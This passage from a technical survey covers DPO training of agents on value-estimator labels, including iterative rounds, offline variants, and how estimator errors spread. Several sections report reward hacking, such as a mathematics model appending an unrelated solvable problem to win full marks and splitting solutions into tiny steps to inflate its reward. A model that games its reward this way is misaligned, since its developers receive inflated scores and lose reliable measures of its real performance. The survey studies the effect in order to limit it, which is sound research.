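After this pass, the label "shelf beats cabinet" is wrong. The agent now opens the door, so going to the cabinet always succeeds, while going to the shelf still succeeds only 70% of the time. More training on the old labels would push the agent further towards the shelf and lower its success rate from 0.75 towards 0.70. The old value estimate for the cabinet was correct for the earlier agent, which often left the door shut.

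### What to renew in each round

Before training, a developer can predict the gain only from the old policy's games. The agent reached the cabinet in 60% of them, so the forecast is 0.086 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.386, more than twice the true gain of 0.171. If training changes both probabilities by only a tenth as much, the forecast is 0.039 and the true gain is 0.036. The error is a hundred times smaller because it is the product of two changes, in what the agent does at the cabinet and in how often it gets there, and each is a tenth as large.

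A network trained on recorded states may get better in common states and worse in rare ones. If the new policy then visits the rare states more often, it can play worse overall even though it improved on average across the recorded states. This is the argument for small steps. A larger β makes the step smaller when the labels are soft, but with hard labels the developer has to limit the learning rate or the number of updates.

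Fresh games show which states the new policy reaches and how well it plays there, and refitting the estimator to them corrects labels such as the one for the cabinet. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two reward-based methods on robots over several rounds and updated the reward model in each round for a similar reason. A reward model trained only on the first policy's behaviour might wrongly score new behaviour from later policies.

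The reference policy should usually move too. If it stays at the starting policy, the target is still $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Q/\beta}$ after any number of rounds. Suppose a good action starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 against an alternative, and its Q-value is 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, its odds can rise only by a factor of e², to about 1 to 135. Resetting the reference after each round multiplies the odds by e² per round, so the action has a probability of 29% after three rounds.

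Resetting the reference also carries earlier preferences forward. In the cabinet example, a refitted estimator gives the cabinet a score of 1 and the shelf 0.7. A second pass from the reset reference gives a success rate of 0.94, compared with 0.99 from the original reference, because the reset policy starts with a strong preference for the shelf. A third pass would remove most of this difference if the estimator is accurate.

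### Three rounds in a text game

Choudhury's AgentPRM uses new games, a new estimator and a new reference policy in each round. The policy and the estimator are both 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, and the policy is first trained by imitation. It then trains for several hundred steps per round with *online DPO*, in which the policy proposes new candidate actions throughout training and the estimator ranks them. The candidates therefore come from the current policy, while the estimator and the reference policy stay fixed until the next round.

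Choudhury penalises departures from the previous round's policy because the estimator was trained on games which that policy played. The estimator's scores may become less reliable as the new policy moves further from the previous one.

The results on 134 ALFWorld games with unfamiliar layouts were:

| Policy | Success rate | Success rate when ranking 16 candidates at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 64.9% | 67.9% |
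| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

The average number of actions per game also fell, from 14.9 to 12.7. With the same prompt, GPT-4o succeeded in 65.7% of games and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 76.1%, so a small trained model outperformed much larger models that had not been trained on this game.

The first two rounds added 12 and 16 successful games. The last added only three, which could be chance. The number of games needed for these gains is less certain, because Choudhury gives 10,000 games per round when describing the main experiment, but 70,000 when comparing the same success rates with InversePRM.

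Success levelled off within each round, which Choudhury attributes to over-optimisation, and rose again after the next estimator was ready. This suggests that more training steps alone would not have produced the later gains. It is unclear how much the new estimator contributed, because the recorded states and the reference policy changed at the same time.

Two further experiments kept the starting policy and first estimator fixed and changed only how Choudhury gathered training examples. When half the training states came from an expert's games, success peaked at 82%, compared with 73.9% in the ordinary first round. One explanation, based on the lemma, is that a better policy visits states the old policy seldom reached, and training on the expert's states prepares it for them. In the other experiment, Choudhury added an instruction telling the agent to try different strategies when proposing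 candidates, but left it out of the prompt used for training. Success peaked at 84%. One round can therefore achieve more with better states or candidates.

### Improving a policy without new games

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't gather new games. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues introduced PAO-DP, which uses DPO in this setting. Its policy is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in small steps to produce an action. A separate diffusion model imitates the recorded behaviour and serves as the reference policy.

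They used implicit Q-learning for the critic. Its training targets do not depend on the policy being trained, so the critic's scores do not become outdated as that policy changes, unlike AgentPRM's. But there are no new games to test whether the scores remain accurate in the states the new policy reaches.

At each recorded state, PAO-DP samples ten actions from the behaviour model and pairs the logged action with the sample that has the highest Q-value. It then trains the policy with a DPO-style loss that allows for some wrong labels and an ordinary imitation loss on the logged actions.

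Zhang and colleagues compared this with weighted regression, which imitates logged actions and gives more weight to those with higher Q-values. The baseline also used a diffusion policy and implicit Q-learning. The scores below come from D4RL, a collection of recorded robot and maze tasks on which random play scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Tasks | PAO-DP, average over checkpoints | Weighted regression, average over checkpoints | PAO-DP, best checkpoint | Weighted regression, best checkpoint |
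|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 67.5 | 59.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |
| AntMaze | 79.7 | 73.4 | 96.7 | 89.2 |
| Adroit pen | 80.6 | 71.3 | 121.6 | 134.3 |

PAO-DP had the higher average in all three groups, but weighted regression reached a higher peak on the Adroit tasks. It also had a slightly higher peak on the locomotion tasks (84.7 against 84.1), where rewards are more frequent. The averages are more useful to a developer with only recorded data, because finding the best checkpoint requires testing policies in the environment.

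The comparison does not isolate the effect of the preference loss, because PAO-DP also learns from newly sampled actions, whereas weighted regression uses only logged ones. In a better-controlled experiment on one Kitchen task, Zhang and colleagues changed only which sampled action they compared with the logged one. Using the highest-scoring action gave better results than using the middle or lowest one. On the same task, changing the weight of the policy-improvement loss had little effect on PAO-DP but a large effect on two weighted-regression methods.

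Preferences can also keep the size of the difference between two Q-values. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sample two actions from the current policy and score them with two models. A critic estimates their Q-values, and a behaviour model μ estimates how typical each action is of the recorded data. The policy minimises a squared error that is zero when

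$$\log\frac{\pi(a_1\mid s)}{\pi(a_2\mid s)}=Q(s,a_1)-Q(s,a_2)+\frac1\lambda\log\frac{\mu(a_1\mid s)}{\mu(a_2\mid s)}$$

where λ sets the influence of the behaviour model. They used λ = 1 throughout, which gives the same target as DPO with β at 1 and the behaviour model as the reference. Because the loss has a finite target, it doesn't push the margin upwards forever as a hard label does.

The method scored highest on five of six AntMaze tasks, but Srinivasan and Knottenbelt took the competing scores from other papers, so differences in implementation may explain part of the lead. Their comparison of two versions of the method is more informative. One version used a critic that estimated values only for the recorded behaviour, while the other kept updating its critic as the policy changed.

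On six locomotion datasets, the fixed-behaviour critic averaged 80.0 and the updated critic 82.7. On the four medium and large AntMaze datasets, the averages were 29 and 78. In these mazes, the agent has to combine parts of different recorded routes. A critic that assumes the recorded behaviour will continue underrates a good turn if the recorded agent usually got lost afterwards. These results are the clearest evidence here that the critic should track the policy as it improves, and that this can matter even without new data. Replacing the fixed-behaviour critic with four independent critics raised scores by at least ten points on each AntMaze dataset.

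### Scores from other sources

Some systems train on automatic scores that are not Q-values for actions. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, written by a language model. They labelled every step with its solution's final outcome, as Wang and colleagues did for their web agent, but used the model's scores to rank whole solutions. They paired each of the four highest-scoring correct solutions with each of the four lowest-scoring incorrect ones, making 16 pairs per problem, and trained each policy on these pairs in one pass.

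Their loss also weights the steps within a solution. A step with score $r_i$ in the chosen solution gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\eta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta r_j}}$$

and the sign of $\eta$ flips for the rejected solution, so training concentrates on good steps in the former and bad steps in the latter. Across four models, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 2.4 points on the MATH benchmark and by 1.0 to 3.7 on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. Ordinary DPO reduced GSM8K accuracy for three of the four, in one case from 88.3% to 27.3%.

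The step scores may not explain this difference. Xu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.5 and the scores lie between 0 and 1, so no step gets more than 1.65 times the weight of another. The weights also add up to 1, which makes the updates for a ten-step solution about a tenth as large as in ordinary DPO. Smaller updates could account for much of the extra stability. But in an experiment with one model, a moderate $\eta$ worked better than a very small or very large one, which suggests that the scores helped somewhat.

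*NORA-1.5*, the robot-control model, scores proposed movements by how close their predicted result is to an image of the goal. The combined score is this goal score minus half the distance between the proposed movements and those in a demonstration.

One stage of DPO raised the success rate from 77.9% to 82.8% on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated robot tasks, and from 94.5% to 95.0% on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark. On SimplerEnv, the experimenters also compared scoring rules using the same starting model. Scoring only by distance to the final goal image gave 76.4%, which is lower than the 77.9% without DPO. Scoring only by distance to the demonstration gave 81.2%, so most of the benefit in that test came from staying close to demonstrations.

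The pattern was different on a real robot. Across 13 tasks with ten trials each, success rose from 56.9% to 70.0% when the score combined the demonstration with an image of the next subgoal, but only to 57.7% with the demonstration alone. This may be because predictions a few movements ahead are more accurate than predictions of the final result. However, 70.0% was also the best result from three scoring rules, each tested on only 130 trials, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

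*Agentic-DPO* shows that a developer with expert recordings may not need an estimator. The expert's action is always labelled as preferred, so a change in the policy does not reverse the labels. But the training states all come from the expert's attempts, while the lemma depends on the states the new policy visits. Some of those may follow mistakes that the expert never had to correct.

### Other uses of the same critic

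A developer who has already trained a critic can use it without DPO. In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared three alternatives for a phone agent that learned from recorded attempts. They first trained a vision-language model to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen, then froze it and trained a small critic on its internal features. The first step helped make the critic's estimates depend on the action as well as the screen.

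They used the same critic for each method and changed only the policy's training objective. The results on web-shopping tasks were:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, the original policy | 25.0% |
| Weighted imitation of logged actions | 19.4% |
| Policy gradient | 37.5% |
| Imitation of the best of 16 sampled actions | 58.0% |

Weighted imitation learns only from the one action recorded in each state. The *policy gradient* method samples actions from the policy, then raises the probability of those with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. Imitating the best of 16 candidates also uses newly sampled actions, but it never directly lowers an action's probability. Bai and colleagues imitate the best candidate only if its estimated advantage is positive, and their results improved as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16.

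This is a controlled comparison of the three objectives, but it does not include DPO. DPO can learn from several candidates in each state, as best-of-16 imitation does, but it also pushes probabilities down, as a policy gradient does, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this made their policy-gradient results unstable. Their experiment therefore can't show whether DPO would have scored closer to 58.0% or 37.5%.

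The quality of the critic mattered about as much as the objective. When the critic was trained with Monte Carlo targets instead of temporal-difference learning, best-of-16 imitation reached only 37.5%. Using the vision-language model without the preparatory training gave 31.9%.

Another option is to use the critic only at run time, without training the policy on it. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to imitate recorded behaviour, sampled several actions from it at each step, and took the one with the highest Q-value. They argue that training a policy on the critic makes less sense when the data are fixed, because the improved policy can't collect the games that would correct the critic's errors.

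With an implicit Q-learning critic, their method averaged 68.5% success over 30 simulated tasks, compared with 47.9% for a policy trained with the critic. That comparison favours run-time ranking, because Lin and colleagues chose the number of candidates for each task from its final results and allowed the trained policy only one action. They also tested run-time ranking with both kinds of policy on a set of puzzles, which is a fairer comparison:

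| Candidates ranked | Policy trained with the critic | Policy trained only to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 63.6% | 32.0% |
| 4 | 71.6% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 68.9% | 78.2% |
| 32 | 66.2% | 76.4% |

Ranking candidates at run time greatly improved both the imitation policy and the policy trained with the critic. The critic-trained policy did better with up to four candidates, and the imitation policy did better with eight or more. Their best scores differed by less than the critic-trained policy's scores varied between runs. These experiments didn't include DPO.

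AgentPRM compares DPO training with ranking candidates at run time, using the same first estimator for both. Ranking 16 candidates from the starting policy gave 67.9%, DPO training alone gave 73.9%, and combining them gave 84.3%, so the two methods complemented each other.

The practical combination depends on how much computation each candidate requires. Lin and colleagues' small network could generate and rank 32 actions in about half a millisecond. A language-model agent needs far more computation per candidate because it has to write out the reasoning and command for each one. Training may also be the only way to find good actions that the original policy almost never proposes, since run-time ranking can choose only among the candidates it receives.

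### When repeated DPO becomes unstable

Repeated training on preferences can take a policy well beyond its original behaviour. In Rho and colleagues' robot experiments, the policy makes a batch of attempts, a preference rule selects the best ones, and training shifts the policy towards them before the next batch. After three rounds of 50 attempts, a real robot's maximum carrying height had risen from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres. Their main method trains one version of the policy on the selected attempts and another on all successful ones, then amplifies the difference between them.

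They also tested DPO over repeated rounds with diffusion policies and found that the standard version was unstable. A diffusion model has no simple formula for the probability of an action, so the loss uses the *denoising error*, which measures how badly the model reconstructs an action after noise has corrupted it. Let $m$ be this error, with + for the preferred sample and − for the rejected one. The DPO margin becomes

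$$\beta\Big[\big(m^{+}_{\text{ref}}-m^{+}_{\theta}\big)+\big(m^{-}_{\theta}-m^{-}_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

The margin grows if the policy reconstructs the preferred sample better than the reference does, or the rejected sample worse. The preferred sample can contribute only a limited amount because its error can't fall below zero, but the rejected sample's error can keep rising. If the reference has an error of 0.05 on both samples, reconstructing the preferred one perfectly adds 0.05 to the sum in brackets, while reconstructing the rejected one very badly could add far more. Training can therefore lower the loss without making preferred behaviour more likely, and may damage the policy.

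Rho and colleagues capped the rejected sample's contribution at 0.02 and penalised any increase in its error beyond that. They reset the reference to the previous round's policy, kept preferred and rejected attempts from earlier rounds, limited the size of each gradient and averaged the policy's weights over time. These changes made training much more stable, but Rho and colleagues did not report how much each helped. Their preferences compared whole attempts and used no critic, so wrong value estimates did not cause the instability.

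Even the stabilised DPO changed the robot's behaviour less than the paper's main method on all three tasks that required unfamiliar behaviour. But the main method's success rate fell to about 30% on one of these tasks, which rewarded a longer detour before lifting an object. The initial policy had made almost the same detour every time, so there was little variety to learn from.

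## How the estimator's errors reach and grow in the policy

When a value estimator labels the preference pairs, its errors become training targets. Many do little harm because they concern actions of nearly equal value or cancel out across pairs. Others grow because training can turn a small error in the scores into a large change in the policy's behaviour, which can expose further errors.

### What a wrong label costs

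In the mug game, the estimator scores the shelf (action A) at 0.7 and the cabinet (action B) at 0.5, and the reference policy chooses A 40% of the time. Suppose the score for B is right but the score for A may be too high. Hard labels push the policy towards always choosing A, with these results:

| True value of A | Success before training | Success if the policy always chooses A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
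| 0.70 (the label is right) | 0.58 | 0.70 | +0.12 |
| 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.10 | −0.24 |

The effect of labelling mistakes depends on their size as well as the error rate. Suppose a label prefers A to B, and B is worth 0.50. The label is wrong whether A is worth 0.45 or 0.10, but the loss is 0.05 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. If each right label added 0.12 in value and each wrong one took away 0.03, training would improve the policy on average as long as fewer than 80% of the labels were wrong. If each wrong label took away 0.24, that limit would fall to a third.

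Estimators tend to make the less harmful kind of mistake. The critic in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, for example, erred most often on pairs with nearly equal scores. Giving a very high score to a rare action with a very low true value is more dangerous.

### Errors that cancel and errors that agree

Suppose 25% of labels are wrong, independently, and the policy treats a group of similar states alike. With one pair in the group, the policy learns the wrong preference 25% of the time. With nine pairs, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones only 5% of the time, and with 25 pairs, 0.3% of the time. This averaging works only if the policy can't memorise each pair separately.

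Averaging also fails if the errors are all in the same direction. If the estimator overrates going to the shelf in all 25 states, the labels contain no opposing errors to cancel out, and more pairs of the same kind only strengthen the wrong rule.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of error mathematically in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Their labels come from a vote rather than a value estimator. A language model answers each question 32 times, the most common answer counts as correct, and a variant of online DPO trains the model to prefer answers that match it.

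For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the chance that the model answers correctly. If ρ is 0.6, a single answer is wrong 40% of the time, the majority of 33 answers about 12% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2% of the time. If ρ is 0.4, those error rates become 60%, about 88% and about 98%. Extra votes reduce random variation in the label, but they make a wrong label more likely when the model is wrong more often than right.

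Wang and colleagues also bound the policy's loss on the true preferences. The bound is the sum of the training loss, the average mismatch between the labels and the true preferences, and a term that shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Adding pairs doesn't reduce the mismatch. This part of the proof assumes that the pairs are independent but not that the labels come from voting, so it also covers labels from a fixed value estimator.

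A value estimator's errors may begin as chance and then become permanent, which blurs the distinction between random and systematic error. If the agent was unlucky in the few recorded games where it went to the shelf, the estimator may learn a low score for that state and give it every time, so scoring the state again doesn't help. The error can cancel only against different errors in other states that the policy treats alike.

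Some training methods also produce errors that are biased in one direction. *Q-learning*, a form of temporal-difference learning, builds its target from the highest-scoring next action. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that this leads to overestimates because taking the maximum tends to select actions whose errors are positive, and the inflated target then raises the estimates for earlier states. Suppose every next action is truly worth 0.5 and each estimate is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The maximum of two estimates averages 0.55, and the maximum of ten is almost always 0.6. An action that leads to a screen with ten buttons therefore gets a higher score than one that leads to a screen with two, even if both are equally good. Monte Carlo targets don't have this bias because they take no maximum.

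*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) measured a related error in HIL-SERL, a method in which a person can take over from the robot. In successful attempts that included such an intervention, the critic's scores for the robot's poor movements were higher than the returns that followed, by between 0.019 and 0.114 across all five tasks. The experimenters attribute this to temporal-difference learning passing credit for the eventual success back to the poor movements before the rescue. A critic with this error could label a bad movement as preferred, and could do so consistently, because people step in when the robot is doing badly.

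Pair frequency can distort what the policy learns even when every label is right. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) demonstrates this with three actions and a policy whose single adjustable parameter can't fit every preference. DPO raised the average reward when the data contained ten of each comparison, but when the numbers were uneven, it reversed the order of two actions and lowered the average reward below its starting level. Requiring a minimum score gap changes how often each comparison appears, so it can cause a similar problem even as it removes wrong labels.

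### How a doubtful score becomes a firm preference

Hard labels train the policy as strongly on a near-tie as on a clear win. Suppose the estimator scores A at 0.51 and B at 0.50, but their true values are 0.10 and 0.50. With soft labels and β at 0.1, the policy's optimal probability of choosing A rises only from 0.40 to 0.42, and its success rate falls from 0.34 to 0.33. With a hard label, the loss has no finite optimum, so continued training pushes the probability of A towards 1 and the success rate towards 0.10.

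Voting has the same problem. The winning answer becomes the label whether 17 of 32 answers agree or all 32 do.

Soft labels preserve the estimator's uncertainty, but they don't help when the estimator is confidently wrong. If it scores A at 0.7 and the alternative at 0.5, but A's true value is 0.10, the soft-label target still gives A a probability of 0.83, and the policy's success rate falls to 0.17.

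How far an error in the scores shifts the soft-label target depends on β. If each score is off by at most ε, the odds between two actions can be wrong by a factor of up to

$$e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}$$

For errors of up to 0.1, this factor is 1.2 with β at 1, 7.4 with β at 0.1, and 55 with β at 0.05. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves a similar result for whole policies, in which the bound on the distance between the intended and actual policies grows exponentially in ε/β. (The paper uses β for the inverse of DPO's β.) A large β keeps the policy's errors small but also limits improvement when the critic is right, and the paper concludes that no fixed β resolves this trade-off.

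### How selection finds the overestimates

An action can get the highest score in its set because it is good or because the estimator overrates it. The second explanation becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. This effect is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

If the estimator grossly overrates a fraction $p$ of the candidates, a set of $K$ contains at least one of them with probability

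$$1-(1-p)^K$$

as Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, points out. With $p$ at 1%, the chance is 10% for 10 candidates and 87% for 200. Suppose the overrated 1% are all commands to open the fridge. With 200 candidates per state, opening the fridge would be the chosen action in 87% of pairs, and DPO would learn this as a general rule.

Pairing the highest-scored candidate with the lowest-scored one also exposes the policy to underestimates. If the estimator grossly overrates 1% of candidates and grossly underrates another 1%, 18% of ten-candidate sets contain at least one of these misrated actions, and the rule may reject a good action as well as choose a bad one.

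A small example shows how selection can help at first and then do harm. Suppose an action's true value equals its percentile in the estimator's ranking, except that the top 1% are worthless. The highest-scoring of $N$ candidates then has an average true value of

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\times 0.99^{\,N+1}$$

| Candidates | Average percentile of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
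| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.13 |

The true value peaks at nine or ten candidates, while the score keeps rising. This estimator ranks 99% of actions perfectly, so its accuracy on random pairs would be about 98%.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average true reward under best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it doesn't imply that performance must eventually drop.

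Under best-of-N, the winner's percentile $u$ has density $Nu^{N-1}$. As N increases, this density rises for percentiles above $e^{-1/N}$ and falls below it. This threshold is about the 90th percentile when N is 10 and the 99th when N is 100. Selection therefore depends increasingly on the accuracy of the highest scores.

The theorem also covers policies proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Q/\beta}$ as β falls, which is the target of DPO with soft labels in a single state. It doesn't cover training with hard labels or the way one action affects later states. In experiments, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true reward. In some runs they reversed a share of the labels to simulate 25% noise. The true reward rose and then fell in some cases. In others the small model's scores conflicted with the true reward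 from the start, and it was best not to select at all.

Singh's experiments show that a critic can do well on its own training task and still choose bad actions. He tested *contrastive critics*, which learn to recognise which future goals tend to follow an action. In a simple two-dimensional problem with exactly known values, the critics trained on short movements and then chose among 256 candidates, 71% of which were longer than any in the training data. The best movement was always a short one. *Regret* is the value lost compared with the best candidate:

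| How the action was chosen | Average regret | Choices outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Critic trained by temporal-difference learning | 0.078 | 1% |
| At random | 0.570 | 71% |
| Contrastive critic, normalised scores | 0.644 | 60% |
| Contrastive critic with some value training | 0.856 | 78% |
| Contrastive critic, raw scores | 0.978 | 94% |

All three contrastive critics did worse on average than random choice, though the normalised version varied so much between runs that its difference from random is unclear. When there were more candidates to choose from, the critics selected actions with higher scores but lower true values.

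Across eight simulated tasks, the same critics scored 0.96 to 1.00 at telling a real future goal from an unrelated one, where 0.5 is chance. Their weaker ranking seems to come from the training signal. On one maze task, training the same network on values raised its rank correlation with a reference ordering from 0.41 to 0.70, while giving the contrastive critic a more flexible network raised it only to 0.46. The reference ordering came from other value-trained critics, which may favour value training somewhat.

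In that maze, however, the consequences were small. Singh carried out one selected action per attempt and then let the same policy finish. Compared with taking a random candidate, selecting with the value-trained critic raised the return by 0.012, and selecting with the raw contrastive critic raised it by 0.007. The difference between the two critics was too small to distinguish from chance. A competent policy can recover from most single bad actions. But a policy trained on the critic's labels repeats the critic's errors at every step, so the effect could be much larger.

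*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) tested a robot-control model, MolmoAct2, by having it take the candidate that a critic scored highest at each decision. As the number of candidates grew, the winner's estimated lead over the average rose steadily, but the success rate collapsed on all four groups of tasks. Four candidates was the best setting on every task the robot could still do, with one tie. The same critic was useful when it only slightly corrected the movements the model was already going to make, so its scores were good enough near familiar behaviour.

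Zainullina and colleagues report a milder case in a software agent that uses a critic to choose the best of several proposed actions at each step. Selection raised the critic's average scores on failed attempts, an effect they call value hacking. The agent still solved more problems than it did without the critic, and its success rate levelled off at eight candidates without collapsing.

### When the policy leaves the estimator's data

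In these selection experiments, the critic chose among actions from an unchanged policy. DPO changes the policy, so the candidates gradually become less like those the estimator was trained on.

In a run of online DPO with an estimator trained on 10,000 games, Choudhury observed that the agent's success rate began to fall from 82% after 400 training steps and eventually reached 70%. Meanwhile, the estimated value of the agent's actions on validation data kept rising. Choudhury attributes this to the policy exploiting the estimator outside the range of games the estimator was trained on.

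Choudhury trained an ensemble of estimators on separate parts of the data, but it did not reveal the problem because every estimator's scores rose as success fell. An ensemble can expose errors that differ between its members. If every member learns the same misleading pattern, or extends it to new actions in the same way, they will all make the same error.

In Choudhury's other run, the drop from about 64% to 32% came instead from noise in the estimator. It happened early, before the policy could have changed much. The agent had first learned to play by imitation, and the noisy labels made it unlearn some of that skill. The later recovery is consistent with errors partly cancelling over many pairs.

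*Reward shaping* prevented this drop. When Choudhury mixed a second policy's advantages into the targets, success rose steadily for 700 steps. A simplified calculation shows why. With eight games per action, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.25. If the true gap is 0.1 and the noise is Gaussian, the label is wrong 34% of the time. Mixing in an equal share of a noise-free estimate with the same gap halves the noise and lowers the error rate to 21%. Shaping can't correct a bias that both sources share. Choudhury also did not test it against the later kind of decline.

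Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) give clear examples of exploitation in *ScalePRM*. They used a policy-gradient method instead of DPO to train a mathematics model, with a process reward model judging its written solutions. Without rules on the format, the model learned to end its answers with an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The reward model graded the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero.

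When 40% of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.30 from this part of the reward. Splitting the same solution into 20 steps, 19 of them correct, raises this to 0.38, although the mathematics hasn't improved. Under another reward formula, the model put its whole solution into a single step. A value estimator for an agent could have similar weaknesses. For example, it might learn that long games usually succeed and then overrate actions that only prolong the game.

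Over-optimisation can also happen without an estimator. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models on human preferences to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO, which has a finite target margin, and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it reaches a set size. They tested three model sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, and seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

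All three methods could go too far. As the trained policy moved away from the reference policy, its win rate rose and then fell, roughly following

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Gao and colleagues had earlier found the same formula for reinforcement learning against a reward model. With a weak penalty for leaving the reference policy, the models performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model was the most prone to over-optimisation and the largest the least. IPO was more resistant than the other two, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

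The usual training metrics were poor indicators of whether the policy was getting better or worse. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had much relation to the win rate. For IPO, accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. The relation disappeared among models of the same size.

This is partly because the loss does not constrain the probabilities of unseen actions. Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. Both sequences became less likely during training, and some sequences outside the data became much more likely. When the labels come from a value estimator, training can therefore move the policy to actions that the estimator has never scored, even if all the labels are right.

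The policy can also exaggerate simple features of the labels. In the same experiments, length explained more of the implicit reward in small models than in large ones. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation. If an estimator's errors correlate with an easily recognised feature, such as longer reasoning before a command, a small policy may learn that feature more readily than the quality of the action.

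### How mistakes carry over into later rounds

New games correct some of these errors. If the estimator overrated the shelf, the new policy goes there often, the games show how often it fails, and the next estimator can give the shelf a lower score.

Underestimates are harder to correct. Suppose a wrong label lowers the probability of going to the cabinet from 0.6 to 0.01. If all 10,000 games in a round reach this decision, the policy goes to the cabinet in 100 of them instead of 6,000. That leaves far less evidence for correcting the mistake in the next estimator, and few pairs include the cabinet because the policy rarely proposes it.

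Overrated actions can spread quickly if the estimator doesn't change, because each round makes them more common among the candidates and therefore among the chosen actions. With ten candidates per set, an action that makes up 1% of samples appears in 10% of sets. If training on those sets raises its share to 5%, it appears in 40% of sets in the next round, and at a share of 20% it appears in 89%.

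Wang and colleagues observed an extreme version with majority votes, where each new policy produces its own labels. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME25, a set of hard competition problems that it almost never solved, so nearly all the labels were wrong from the start. Over time the model's answers to each question became almost identical, and its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar collapse after 150 steps when they rewarded agreement among 16 solutions, because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

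When a value estimator learns from real outcomes, a failed game counts as a failure however confident the policy was. Voting lacks this safeguard, and the estimator loses it if the outcomes are an AI's judgements, as in *VEM*, or if no new games are available.

### How often imperfect scores still help

These failures stand beside many cases in which imperfect scores improved performance:

| Study | Source of the scores | Use of the scores | Result |
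|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury | Value estimator | Labels for online DPO | Success rose from 64.9% to 88.1% over three rounds |
| Wang and colleagues | Majority vote | Labels for a variant of online DPO | Accuracy rose in 27 of 30 tests |
| Rahman and colleagues | Process reward model that judges correctness | Reward for a policy-gradient method | Average accuracy rose from 34.5% to 47.4% |
| Zainullina and colleagues | Value estimator | Choice between actions at run time | Success rose from 22.8% to 32.4% |
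| *Adjoint Guidance Flow* | Value estimator | Choice between actions at run time | Success collapsed as candidates increased |

Wang and colleagues' method failed to improve on the original model in three tests. In one, the score fell by less than a point. In the other two, both on AIME25, the models collapsed; they had started with accuracies of 0.8% and 0.3%, the lowest of the 30. The method seems to work when the labels are right often enough and to fail when nearly all of them are wrong. Plain DPO might have done worse, because it lacks some of the method's protections.

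Rahman and colleagues trained their reward model on another model's verdicts, without access to the correct answers. After they closed the loopholes that earlier policies had exploited, the policy trained with this reward model exceeded the 43.9% average of a policy trained by checking answers against the known solutions.

Of these studies, only Choudhury's tests DPO on labels from a value estimator. It provides the strongest evidence for both sides, since the same system improved over three rounds but declined in a longer run. However, it covers only one text game and small models. The other studies show that parts of the process can go wrong, such as the choice of the best candidate or the DPO loss, but not how often they go wrong in combination.

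PAO-DP, Zhang and colleagues' method for recorded data, also trains on pairs ranked by a critic. On the Adroit pen tasks, its best checkpoint did far better than its checkpoints did on average. Either training past the peak or ordinary instability could explain this gap.

The gains also depend on when training stops. Wang and colleagues reported the final checkpoint of every run, reasoning that a developer without correct answers can't tell when a decline begins. Choudhury's first main round stopped after 400 steps, about where success began to fall in the longer training run.

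## Ways to limit the damage from wrong labels

A developer can change the loss, the choice of pairs, or the estimator's scores before ranking, and can also intervene between rounds. Most published tests of these remedies use text preferences whose labels the experimenters flipped at random. A value estimator's mistakes tend to cluster in particular states and actions, so a remedy that works well on random flips may do little to limit the damage from these mistakes, and one popular correction can make it worse.

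### Assuming that some labels are wrong

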